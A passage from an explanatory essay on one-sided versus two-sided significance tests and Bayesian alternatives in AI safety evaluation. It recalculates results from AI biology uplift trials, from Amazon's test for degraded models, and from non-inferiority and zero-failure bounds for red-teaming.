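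A description that passes may still be partly wrong. GPT-5 often combined several differences in one description, and Pope and colleagues acknowledge that some clauses may be inaccurate. If a description calls the new model both more cautious and more honest, it could pass because of the caution alone, and the direction of the honesty claim would be untested.

#### What splitting costs

The cost in power is considerable. For the 500-prompt comparison, an evaluator would need about 1,080 prompts to have 80% power with an ordinary two-sided test. Suppose the evaluator uses half of them to find the direction and the other half for a one-sided 5% test. The true difference is 2.8 standard errors with all the prompts, but only 2.8/√2 = 1.98 with half of them. The chance of finding the right direction and then confirming it is

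Φ(1.98) × Φ(1.98 − 1.645) = 0.976 × 0.631 = 62%

Using only about a fifth of the prompts to find the direction raises the power to 72%, which is close to the maximum for any split. To get back to 80% power with an equal split, the evaluator would need about 1,730 prompts, 60% more than the two-sided test requires.

Splitting the data is therefore a poor choice when the only open question is whether a number went up or down. The evaluator can correct for the two directions by doubling the p-value, which loses less statistical power. Splitting is worthwhile when the possible findings are too many to list, as with free-text descriptions, because the evaluator can't correct for an unknown number of alternatives.

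The result also depends on how the prompts are divided. In the fact-editing study, the number of Persona descriptions that passed averaged 41 across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 12. An evaluator who tries several divisions and reports the best is again choosing after seeing the data, so the evaluator has to either fix the division beforehand or report the results of every division tried.

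### Unequal tails

A researcher with a firm prediction may still want to report a large effect in the opposite direction. The psychologists Sanford Braver and Robert Abelson and the sociologist T. A. Nosanchuk proposed versions of a test that allocates most of the false-positive rate to the predicted direction and a little to the other. A common choice is 5% and 0.5%, for a total of 5.5%. Using 4.5% and 0.5% instead keeps the total at 5%.

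Leventhal (1999), in *Updating the Debate on One- versus Two-Tailed Tests*, observed that such a test can have almost the same power as a one-tailed test. The figures below are for a true difference of 2.49 standard errors, which a one-sided 5% test detects 80% of the time.

| Test | Total false-positive rate | Power if the effect is as predicted | Power if it is in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
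| One-sided, 5% | 5% | 80% | 0% |
| Unequal, 5% and 0.5% | 5.5% | 80% | 46% |
| Unequal, 4.5% and 0.5% | 5% | 79% | 46% |
| Two-sided, 2.5% and 2.5% | 5% | 70% | 70% |

The researcher loses one percentage point of power but gains an almost 50% chance of detecting an equally large effect in the other direction. This seems a better choice than a purely one-sided test for nearly anyone who publishes results.

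With 0.5% in the small tail, a result in the unpredicted direction is significant only if z reaches 2.58. In the arrhythmia trial z was about 4 towards harm, so the test would have detected the extra deaths. In METR's first study of developers z was about 2.2 towards a slowdown, so a researcher who had given 0.5% to that direction would have reported nothing significant.

For a safety evaluation, the usual split is the wrong way round, because it makes an improvement easier to report than a worsening. With 40 changed prompts, a developer using 5% for improvement and 0.5% for worsening could announce an improvement after 26 fixes, but would not have to announce a worsening until there were 29 new failures. An auditor could reasonably reverse the two percentages. Either way, the analyst must choose them before seeing the results, because giving the 5% to whichever direction the data favour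 brings the false positive rate back to 10%.

### The probability that the sign is wrong

Bayesian statisticians start from a prior, a distribution that describes which values of the true difference are plausible before the data arrive. The data turn it into a posterior, which describes what is plausible afterwards. A flat prior makes all values equally plausible. With a flat prior and a normal estimate D with standard error s, the posterior is a normal curve centred on D with standard deviation s. If D is positive, the probability that the true difference is negative is

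P(true difference < 0 | data) = Φ(−D/s)

This is exactly the one-sided p-value. George Casella and Roger Berger examined the connection in 1987. In *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, Stephens (2023) describes the one-sided p-value under such a prior as the probability that the true and observed effects have different signs.

The match can be exact for counts too. In the 500-prompt comparison, suppose the prior is flat on the probability that a changed prompt is a fix. After 26 fixes and 14 new failures, the posterior probability that the new version is less safe is 0.030, the same as the one-sided mid-p value.

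The timing of the choice makes no difference here, because the probability of 3% depends on the data and the prior, not on what the evaluator planned or would have done with other results. The evaluator then uses Rice and Krakauer's penalties for a wrong sign and for staying undecided to decide what to report. If a wrong sign is 20 times as bad as staying undecided, the evaluator should claim an improvement whenever the probability of a wrong sign is below 5%. If it is 40 times as bad, the limit is 2.5%, and the evaluator should stay undecided. Choosing between Kaiser's threshold and Jones and Tukey's is therefore a judgment about how harmful a wrong sign would be.

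The weak point is the flat prior, which makes an improvement of 50 percentage points as plausible as one of half a point. Stephens notes that the one-sided p-value is the lowest probability of a wrong sign that any prior with a single peak at zero and equal weight on both sides can give. If an evaluator expects new versions to differ from old ones by around 1.3 points and uses a normal prior with that standard deviation, the probability of a wrong sign rises from 3% to 9%.

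A flat prior also gives no special weight to zero. According to *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, the statistician Harold Jeffreys accepted this use of tail areas only if "there is no question whether the difference is zero". In *Three insights from a Bayesian interpretation of the one-sided P value* (2017), Maarten Marsman and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers likewise regard p-values as tests of direction, for use only when the researcher knows from the outset that the null hypothesis is false. The Bayesian argument therefore needs much the same premise as Jones and Tukey's.

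In *Curiouser and Curiouser*, a post on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, Wagenmakers illustrates the difference with a result exactly at the null value. If 20 of the 40 changed prompts had been fixes and 20 had been new failures, the probability of each direction would be 50%, so the result would not indicate which version is safer. But it would support the hypothesis that the versions are equally safe as strongly as 40 changed prompts can.

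### Late choice and the Bayes factor

To test whether there is any difference at all, Bayesians often use a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Here the timing matters again. Suppose the alternative to "no difference" is a prior with equal weight on both sides of zero. An analyst who decides that the effect must be positive removes the negative half and doubles the positive half, so that the total is still 1. The data then have the probability

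P(data | positive) = 2 × P(positive | data) × P(data | some difference)

where P(positive | data) is the posterior probability of a positive effect under the original, symmetric prior. Dividing both sides by the probability of the data under "no difference" gives

one-sided Bayes factor = 2 × P(positive | data) × two-sided Bayes factor

A probability cannot exceed 1, so choosing the direction can at most double the Bayes factor. If the analyst chooses the direction the data favor, the probability is at least one half, so the choice never lowers the Bayes factor. Morey and Wagenmakers set out a general relation of this kind in *Simple relation between Bayesian order-restricted and point-null hypothesis tests* (2014).

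With 26 fixes, 14 new failures and a flat prior for the probability of a fix, the two-sided Bayes factor is 1.16, so the data are only slightly more probable if the versions differ than if they don't. The Bayes factor is 2 × 0.97 × 1.16 = 2.24 for improvement alone and 0.07 for worsening alone, and the two-sided value is the average of these two. An evaluator who chose to test for improvement after seeing the counts should report 1.16, just as someone using a significance test should report the two-sided p-value.

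Choosing the direction after seeing the data also doubles the upper bound on the error rate. If there is no true difference, the Bayes factor for a direction fixed in advance averages 1, so it can reach 20 at most 5% of the time. The larger of the two one-sided Bayes factors can reach 20 up to 10% of the time.

Even when doubled, the evidence may be modest. *Understanding Bayes* calculates that a normal prior centred on zero can give a Bayes factor of at most about 2.1 for a two-sided p-value of 0.05. Restricting the prior to the observed direction raises this maximum to 4.1. For this reason, *why significance testers should reject the argument to redefine statistical significance* (2017) attributes the disagreement between p-values and Bayesian tests to the prior. Without a lump of prior probability (often one half) on exactly zero, the p-value tends to be close to the posterior probability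 of the null hypothesis.

The limit of two applies to the comparison with a two-sided Bayes factor. Reversing a prediction can make a much larger difference, as *How to quantify the evidence for the absence of a correlation* (Wagenmakers, Verhagen and Ly, 2015) shows. The paper reanalyses nine attempts to replicate a finding that lonely people take warmer baths and showers. In one attempt, with 197 participants, lonelier people reported taking slightly colder ones.

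| Alternative to "no correlation" | How strongly the data favour "no correlation" |
|---|---|
| Lonely people bathe warmer, as predicted | 31 to 1 |
| A correlation in either direction | 2.2 to 1 |
| Lonely people bathe colder | 1.1 to 1 |

The last figure, the two-sided Bayes factor, is the average of the two one-sided ones. A researcher who kept to the original prediction would report strong evidence against it, while one who decided afterwards that loneliness ought to make people bathe in colder water could report that the same data favor neither hypothesis.

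## What happened in AI studies that tested only for harm?

Researchers have used one-sided tests for harm to check whether AI helps people with dangerous tasks, and whether a cheaper version of a model is less accurate. OpenAI, a team led by the research organisation Active Site, and Amazon have each published such a study. Recalculating their results with two-sided tests doesn't change the main findings, but two other results, each with a one-sided p-value of 0.025, are no longer statistically significant.

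A one-sided test makes it easier to report a significant result in the direction tested, whether that is improvement or harm. A developer who wanted to avoid a finding of harm would therefore prefer a two-sided test or a strict correction for multiple tests.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people with and without AI access on a task to see how much the AI helps. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 people with student-level training each worked on five written research tasks. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The experts who got GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the trial is now interesting mainly for its statistics.

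Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation on a ten-point scale. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students.

OpenAI ran 50 one-sided t-tests, one for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups. None was significant after a Bonferroni correction. If the correction covered all 50 tests, a p-value had to be below 0.001 to be significant.

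Two-sided tests could have added findings that GPT-4 made people perform worse, but they would not have found any uplift that the one-sided tests missed. GPT-4 could conceivably have hurt the students' performance, since they had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

The correction affected power far more than the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test. Each test compared 25 people with 25 others. The table gives the power to detect a true uplift of half a standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people.

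| Test | No correction | Corrected for 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, 5% | 54% | 8% |
| Two-sided, 5% | 41% | 5% |

With the Bonferroni correction, the one-sided test would have needed a true uplift of about 1.2 standard deviations to reach 80% power. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. It also wrote that in evaluations of model risk, false negatives may do much more harm than false positives. A one-sided test suits that priority because it lowers the risk of missing a real uplift, but the correction raises that risk considerably.

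OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, with no correction for multiple tests. The footnote gives no p-value. If the test was one-sided and its p-value was between 0.025 and 0.05, the difference would not have been significant in a two-sided test, even without that correction.

### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the correction soon after the trial appeared. He argued that researchers need it when they search many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, but that this trial had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI should have used a simple test of total accuracy, and that the correction led it to understate the risk.

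He is right that a single test chosen in advance needs no correction. But the footnote presents total accuracy as an analysis OpenAI might have run, not as the main outcome it had chosen beforehand. Completeness rose by similar amounts, 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, so a critic could have singled out completeness. The footnote's result is a good reason to run another trial, but it is weaker evidence than the same result from a planned test.

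Marcus also made an argument that didn't rely on a t-test. OpenAI had counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, and more experts reached that score with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks. Marcus reasoned that if each task were a coin flip, all five would favour GPT-4 only 1 time in 32, which he called significant.

This is a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or 0.031. The two-sided version also counts the case where all five tasks favour the internet-only group, and gives 2/32, or 0.063. The one-sided direction is defensible because the trial tested whether GPT-4 helps. But Marcus chose the test after seeing the results, and he applied it to the experts' high scores, not to the students or to average scores.

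The more serious problem is that the same 50 people did all five tasks. If the half with GPT-4 happened to include stronger biologists, it would tend to lead on every task, so the five results are not independent. The table shows how quickly the probability rises with the correlation between them, assuming that the differences between the groups are roughly normal and that GPT-4 has no effect.

| Correlation between tasks | All five favour GPT-4 | All five favour the same group |
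|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| 0.2 | 7.7% | 15.5% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the one-sided figure above 5%. Ties, which are common when few people reach the threshold, partly offset this by making five outright leads somewhat rarer than in the table.

A colleague whom Marcus quotes made a better version of the argument, pointing out that 9 of the 10 comparisons across experts and students went the same way. If the comparisons were independent coin flips, the chance of at least 9 going in the predicted direction would be 11/1,024, or 0.011 (0.021 two-sided). Correlation affects this count less because the experts and students were different people. If the correlation within each group were 0.2, the one-sided figure would rise to about 0.034 and the two-sided figure to 0.067.

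Marcus also pointed to one task on which 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. He described this as a fourfold difference, but only five experts reached the threshold across both groups. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17 and a two-sided p-value of 0.35. His argument did not depend on that task, and he called for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test without a correction.

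### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind since then recruited novices instead of experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to work on five practical tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. The single preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

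Hong and colleagues preregistered a one-sided test, explaining that their hypothesis was directional. That reason is not enough by Bland and Altman's standard. A regulator concerned only with misuse might do nothing whether AI made no difference or made novices perform worse. But researchers would report the two results differently, and METR's study of programmers had already shown that AI can slow people down even when people expect it to help.

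AI could plausibly have hindered the novices too. On one of the core tasks, the models often gave wrong instructions, and slightly fewer novices completed the task with AI than without. The one-sided p-value for that task was 0.75, which does not distinguish a small hindrance from no effect.

#### The change of test before unblinding

Hong and colleagues preregistered a one-sided z-test for two proportions. This test relies on the normal curve, which is a poor approximation when very few people succeed. Because there were too few successes, they switched to a one-sided Fisher's exact test. They registered this change after the trial had started, but before they learned who was in which group.

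The timing of the switch between tests matters because someone who knows only the total number of successes can tell that a z-test will be unreliable, but not which test will favour AI. The direction also stayed the same, so the switch could not inflate significance the way choosing the direction late does.

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). The one-sided p-value for uplift was 0.759. A one-sided test in the other direction would have given 0.49, so there was no evidence of hindrance either. The two p-values add up to more than 1 because both include the probability of the observed result. The two-sided p-value is 0.75 if you sum the probabilities of all results no more likely than the observed one, and 0.98 if you double the smaller one-sided p-value.

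Hong and colleagues also gave a two-sided 95% interval for the difference in success rates, from 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher. Because the interval includes some uplift, neither the p-value nor the lower observed success rate with AI shows that the models were safe.

#### Cell culture with one side and two

The strongest sign of uplift was on the cell culture task. With AI, 53 of 77 people completed it (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 without AI (55.3%). Hong and colleagues reported a one-sided p-value of 0.059. They also found that among the 128 people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025.

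The table adds the two-sided p-values, and those from the z-test that Hong and colleagues had originally planned.

| Test | Everyone (53 of 77, 42 of 76) | Regular attenders (51 of 64, 40 of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact, one-sided | 0.059 | 0.025 |
| Fisher's exact, two-sided (summed) | 0.097 | 0.050 |
| Fisher's exact, two-sided (doubled) | 0.118 | 0.050 |
| z-test, one-sided | 0.042 | 0.016 |
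| z-test, two-sided | 0.084 | 0.032 |

For the regular attenders, the two-sided p-value from Fisher's test is 0.0504 before rounding, so the result is significant at the 5% level in the one-sided test but just misses it in the two-sided test. The one-sided result would also just miss the 2.5% level that drug regulators prefer for one-sided tests.

Among all participants, changing from the z-test to Fisher's test affected the result more than the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test. The original z-test would have given a significant one-sided p-value of 0.042. Its normal approximation would have been adequate for this task, since 95 people completed it and 58 did not. Hong and colleagues had good reason to change the test for the main outcome, but they applied the change to every task and so lost a significant result on this one. They did this without knowing who had used AI, so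 readers have no reason to suspect them of trying to hide uplift.

An analyst who could choose freely after seeing the data could have reported p-values from 0.016 to 0.118 for the same task. The lowest would support a headline claiming dangerous uplift, and the highest would support one claiming there was none.

Two other choices affect how much weight to give the 0.025. The regular attenders are not exactly the groups that Hong and colleagues randomized, because AI access could have influenced who kept coming. They also tested cell culture and three other secondary outcomes at 5% each without correcting for multiple tests, reasoning that each task involves a separate skill. If AI had no effect on any of the four and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 19%.

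The evidence that AI helped people finish this task sooner is stronger. Averaged over the study period, those with AI succeeded about six days earlier, with a 95% interval from 1 to 11 days. The p-value of 0.02 isn't labelled as one-sided or two-sided, but the interval implies that it is two-sided. Hong and colleagues also ran a log-rank test, which compares how quickly successes accumulate in two groups, and labelled its p-value of 0.012 as one-sided. Doubling it gives 0.024, so the difference in speed is significant whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. However, both analyses were exploratory.

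#### Counting the steps

Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people reached the step with AI than without it. If each step is treated as a coin flip, as in Marcus's method, the chance of getting at least 21 out of 22 would be about 1 in 180,000.

That figure would be badly misleading because the 22 comparisons repeat much of the same information. Nobody can reach a later step without passing the earlier ones, and the same people attempted several tasks. Hong and colleagues instead fitted a Bayesian model of how far each person got. The probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is some evidence of uplift, but much weaker evidence than the coin-flip figure would suggest.

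#### What the one-sided test saved

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the core tasks. They calculated that a one-sided 5% test would need 75 people per group for 90% power. The formula that reproduces their figure gives 92 per group for a two-sided 5% test, which raises the total from 150 people to 184. A simpler formula, which does not pool the two groups when estimating the variance, gives about 72 per group for the one-sided test and 89 for the two-sided test.

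A one-sided test needs fewer participants, which is a substantial saving when each person spends eight weeks in a laboratory. But if the study's assumptions had been right, a two-sided test with the same 153 participants would still have had about 84% power. The main problem was that only 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, about a third of the expected rate. Hong and colleagues estimated afterwards that they had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, a shortfall that a one-sided test could not make up.

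### When the number of sides makes no difference

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect on written and computer-based tasks. The study compared answers that 57 novices produced with AI models and with the internet alone, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest task. It described the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

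The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues give the odds ratio and its interval for accuracy, and use two-sided p-values for other measures, such as answer length and how confident people sounded.

On a logarithmic scale, the interval implies a z of about 5.8. The one-sided p-value would be about 3 in a billion and the two-sided p-value about 6 in a billion, so the choice of test makes no practical difference to the overall result. It could still affect how one reads the results for the separate sets of questions. People without AI scored slightly higher on one of the eight sets, 0.582 compared with 0.534. Zhang and colleagues report this difference, though they treat it as statistically insignificant. A p-value for uplift alone would not show it.

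Other trials are so small that neither test can detect much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory on a laboratory task. Three of the five people with AI completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.26 and a two-sided p-value of 0.52.

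Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis tests do not suit uplift trials, because people differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record where people get stuck and how the AI helps or misleads them. That is sensible for a pilot with ten people, but a regulator deciding whether a model provides dangerous uplift still needs an estimate of how large the uplift is and some measure of the uncertainty. The two larger trials provide both.

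### Amazon's test for a degraded model

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used a one-sided test to check whether altering a trained model had made it less accurate. Companies often alter models to make them faster and cheaper to run, for example by storing their numbers less precisely. The researchers measured accuracy rather than safety, but the same test works for any measure with pass or fail results.

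The method is an exact one-sided McNemar test. It uses the same coin-flip calculation as the 500-prompt comparison, but tests for unusually many new failures instead of unusually many fixes. The analyst counts the questions that only the original model got right (b) and those that only the altered model got right (c). The p-value is the probability of getting at least b heads in b + c flips of a fair coin.

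#### Running an unchanged model again

Kübler and colleagues first checked how the test behaved when nothing about the model had changed. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They then repeated the run four times, once with the same settings and three times with different software or hardware. In theory, none of this should affect accuracy. The table shows three of the four comparisons.

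| Change from the first run | Newly wrong (b) | Newly right (c) | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 163 | 168 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| One chip instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| An older type of chip | 327 | 363 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

Even with identical settings, rounding differences changed the result on 331 questions, or 1.3% of the total. A rule that counted any changed answer as damage would therefore raise false alarms, but the McNemar test did not, because new errors and new correct answers were almost equally common.

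All four repeat runs were slightly more accurate than the first. Kübler and colleagues compared each of them with that same first run, so if it scored a little low by chance, all four would tend to look better. The four results are therefore not independent evidence that repetition improves accuracy.

#### A drop of 0.29 points

The closest result came from Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model. Kübler and colleagues changed a setting so that the model stored its working memory of the conversation less precisely. Out of 20,282 questions, the altered model missed 453 that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 395 that the original had missed. The net loss of 58 correct answers lowered accuracy by 0.29 percentage points.

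The one-sided p-value was 0.0251, so the two-sided p-value was twice that, 0.0502. The drop is therefore significant at the 5% level in the one-sided test but not in the two-sided test. If one of the 395 newly solved questions had been a new failure instead, the two-sided p-value would have been about 0.043.

Kübler and colleagues write that their tests can confidently attribute drops as small as 0.3% to real degradation, but "confidently" is too strong for this model. The best reason to believe in the drop is that the same setting clearly damaged the smaller model. The altered version of that model failed 1,241 questions the original had solved and solved 1,042 the original had failed, so accuracy fell by 0.79 points. The one-sided p-value was 0.000017, and the two-sided p-value would be 0.000034.

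### Three tests and a looser error rate

A model can lose a little accuracy everywhere or a lot on one benchmark, and no single test is best at detecting both. Kübler and colleagues therefore use three:

- The pooled test adds up b and c across all benchmarks and runs one McNemar test. It has the most power when the decline is similar everywhere.
- The max drop test calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and takes the largest value. It is best when only one benchmark is affected.
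- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values by adding up their logarithms. It is a compromise between the other two.

The max drop test picks the worst benchmark after seeing the data, but it corrects for that choice. The analyst simulates coin flips for every benchmark, picks the worst one each time, and counts how often the simulated drop is at least as large as the observed one. For the 70B model, the worst benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a large collection of exam-style questions, with 310 new failures and 254 newly solved questions. Tested alone, MMLU-Pro would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.01. Correcting for the choice among five benchmarks raises it to 0.046.

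| Test of the altered 70B model | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Max drop | 0.046 | about 0.09 |
| Fisher's method | 0.076 | about 0.21 |

The two-sided figure in the last row comes from combining two-sided p-values, which treats gains and losses on different benchmarks as if they pointed the same way. None of the two-sided p-values is below 0.05. The pooled one is 0.0502 before rounding.

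Kübler and colleagues report a degradation if any of the three tests is significant at 5%. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the three rates:

P(at least one false alarm) ≤ α + α + α = 3α

At the 5% level, the combined false alarm rate of the three tests is therefore guaranteed to be no more than 15%. The true rate is usually lower, because the tests use the same data and often give false alarms together. Kübler and colleagues simulated between 1 and 20 benchmarks, running 1,000 experiments for each number of benchmarks, and found that the combined rate usually stayed below the limit.

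To keep the chance of a false positive across all three tests to at most 5%, an analyst could require one of the three p-values to be below 0.017. The altered 70B model would then pass even with one-sided tests, because its smallest p-value is 0.025. Its verdict thus depends on two lenient choices: counting only drops and allowing three chances to find one. Kübler and colleagues do not recommend 5% as a general standard.

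The extra tests can be useful, though. For one altered version of the 8B model, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, but the other two tests gave 0.014 and 0.013. On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, this version newly failed 17 questions and newly solved only 4. The max drop result would still be significant if its p-value were doubled, and its one-sided p-value would also meet the stricter 1.7% threshold.

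### Why Amazon's direction is defensible

Kübler and colleagues say they deliberately chose a one-sided test because it detects degradation more easily. That alone would not justify the choice, since every one-sided test has the same advantage in its chosen direction. The better argument is that a company that wants a cheaper model will use the altered version if it is at least as accurate as the original, so only a decline in accuracy gives the company a reason to reject it.

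The test's direction is also the same for every model, whichever version scores higher. Kübler and colleagues provide a program that always tests for a decline, so an analyst who uses it as supplied cannot reverse its direction after seeing the results. The company will reject more harmless changes than it would with a two-sided 5% test, but that is reasonable if a false alarm leads only to another check.

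The argument is weaker for more drastic alterations. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that developers had retrained after removing many of its internal connections. All three tests easily detected a 2.6-point drop in its overall accuracy. But on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories, its accuracy rose from 38.5% to 46.6%, because it solved 124 questions that the original model had failed and failed only 63 that the original had solved.

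A one-sided test for decline on that benchmark gives a p-value of almost 1, while a two-sided test gives about 0.00001. The gain would not change a decision to reject the model for its overall decline, but a researcher would want to know whether retraining improved the model's reasoning or only made it better at guessing on this benchmark. Kübler and colleagues publish the counts for every benchmark, so readers can find the gain even though the one-sided test can't detect it.

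## Can a one-sided test show that a model is safe?

A one-sided test can show that a model is safe to within a stated margin, but only if the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's trial and the laboratory trial with novices used the opposite null hypothesis, that AI gives no uplift. If such a test finds no significant uplift, the AI may be harmless, or the study may have been too small to detect the uplift.

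### Why finding no harm is not enough

*PresenceBench* (2026) studied how language models adapt to a user's state. Human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 replies from models that followed a policy for adapting, and in 1 of 72 replies from models without it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.116), but the 95% interval runs from 0.6 percentage points fewer failures with the policy to 15.7 points more, so the data are compatible with an extra failure in almost one reply in six. *PresenceBench* rightly did not claim that the policy made the models less safe or safer.

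*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a non-significant p-value can occur because two methods are equivalent or because the test has too little power to tell them apart. In safety testing, this creates a bad incentive, because a developer who wants to report no significant harm is more likely to succeed with 50 prompts than with 5,000.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

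The evaluator can remove that incentive by assuming harm and checking whether the data contradict it. Let δ be the true rise in the rate of harmful answers and M the margin, the largest rise anyone will tolerate. The hypotheses are

null hypothesis: δ ≥ M
alternative: δ < M

If D is the estimated rise and s its standard error, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level when

D + 1.645 × s < M

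The left side is the one-sided 95% upper limit for the rise. Replacing 1.645 with 1.96 gives a test at the 2.5% level, which uses the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies this stricter version to the accuracy of AI decision models. The test is one-sided because only a low estimate of the rise counts against the null hypothesis. Medical researchers call it a non-inferiority test.

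In the 500-prompt comparison, D is −2.4 and s is 1.26. The upper limit is −0.3 at the 5% level and 0.1 at the 2.5% level, both below the margin of 1 point. The z-score is (−2.4 − 1)/1.26 = −2.7, which gives a p-value of 0.0035. The three-sided procedure used this same one-sided test to rule out a rise of more than 1 point.

Other splits of the 40 changed prompts would have given different answers.

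| Fixed | Newly failed | Change in harmful answers | One-sided p for worsening | One-sided 95% upper limit | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 14 | −2.4 points | 0.98 | −0.3 points | No rise of 1 point or more |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.56 | 2.1 points | Neither |
| 15 | 25 | +2.0 points | 0.077 | 4.1 points | Neither |
| 14 | 26 | +2.4 points | 0.040 | 4.5 points | A worsening |

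With 25 new failures, a developer who tested only for harm could have reported no significant worsening, even though harmful answers might have risen by 4 points. Under the reversed test, the developer would have had to report that the data do not show that the new version is acceptably safe.

The reversed test is demanding. At the 5% level, the new version must fix at least 23 of the 40 changed prompts before the evaluator can rule out a rise of 1 point, so with only 500 prompts it has to look better than the old version to prove that it is not much worse. If the two versions are equally safe and 8% of prompts change, the number of prompts needed for 80% power is

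n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.08 / 0.01² ≈ 4,950

Doubling the margin to 2 points cuts this to about 1,240, so a developer can run a smaller test by arguing for a lenient margin.

### What the laboratory trial can rule out

Hong and colleagues found no significant uplift on the core laboratory tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI may have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

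Suppose a regulator had decided beforehand that AI must not double a novice's chance of success. The trial does not meet that standard, because its upper limit of 2.62 is above 2. Even the one-sided 95% limit, about 2.2, is too high, and the reversed test gives a p-value of about 0.07. If AI made no difference and about 6.6% of people succeeded, ruling out a doubling with 80% power would take roughly 365 people in each group, nearly five times as many as took part.

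Hong and colleagues do give an upper bound for a different quantity, the uplift on a "typical" task. They pooled the tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI raises success on such a task 1.42-fold, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that uplift above 2.6-fold is unlikely. The main outcome has the same upper limit only by coincidence. For the core tasks together, the same model gives 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35), so a doubling remains possible there too.

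This bound is useful, but it did not come from a planned safety test. Hong and colleagues added the pooled analysis after the fact, and nobody had said in advance whether a 2.5-fold uplift would be acceptable. They also caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and better tools could help novices more.

### No failures in 300 attempts

Red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, sometimes end with no failures by the model. The evaluator can then compare the model with a maximum tolerable failure rate, p, instead of with an older version. The null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at least p.

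If the rate is exactly p and the attempts are independent, the probability of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If testers see no failures in 300 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, they would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

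A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 and the limit becomes 1 − 0.025^(1/300) = 1.22%. The other 2.5% is wasted here, because the lower limit is zero whatever the number of attempts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the Clopper–Pearson method, the standard exact method for such intervals.

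The rule of three is a shortcut for the one-sided bound. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation above then gives

n × p ≈ −ln(0.05) = 2.996, so p ≈ 3/n

The same steps with 0.025 give 3.7/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. It described 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, which is correct only for a one-sided interval. A safety report should specify which kind of interval it uses.

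| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts without failure, one-sided 95% bound | Attempts without failure, two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 |

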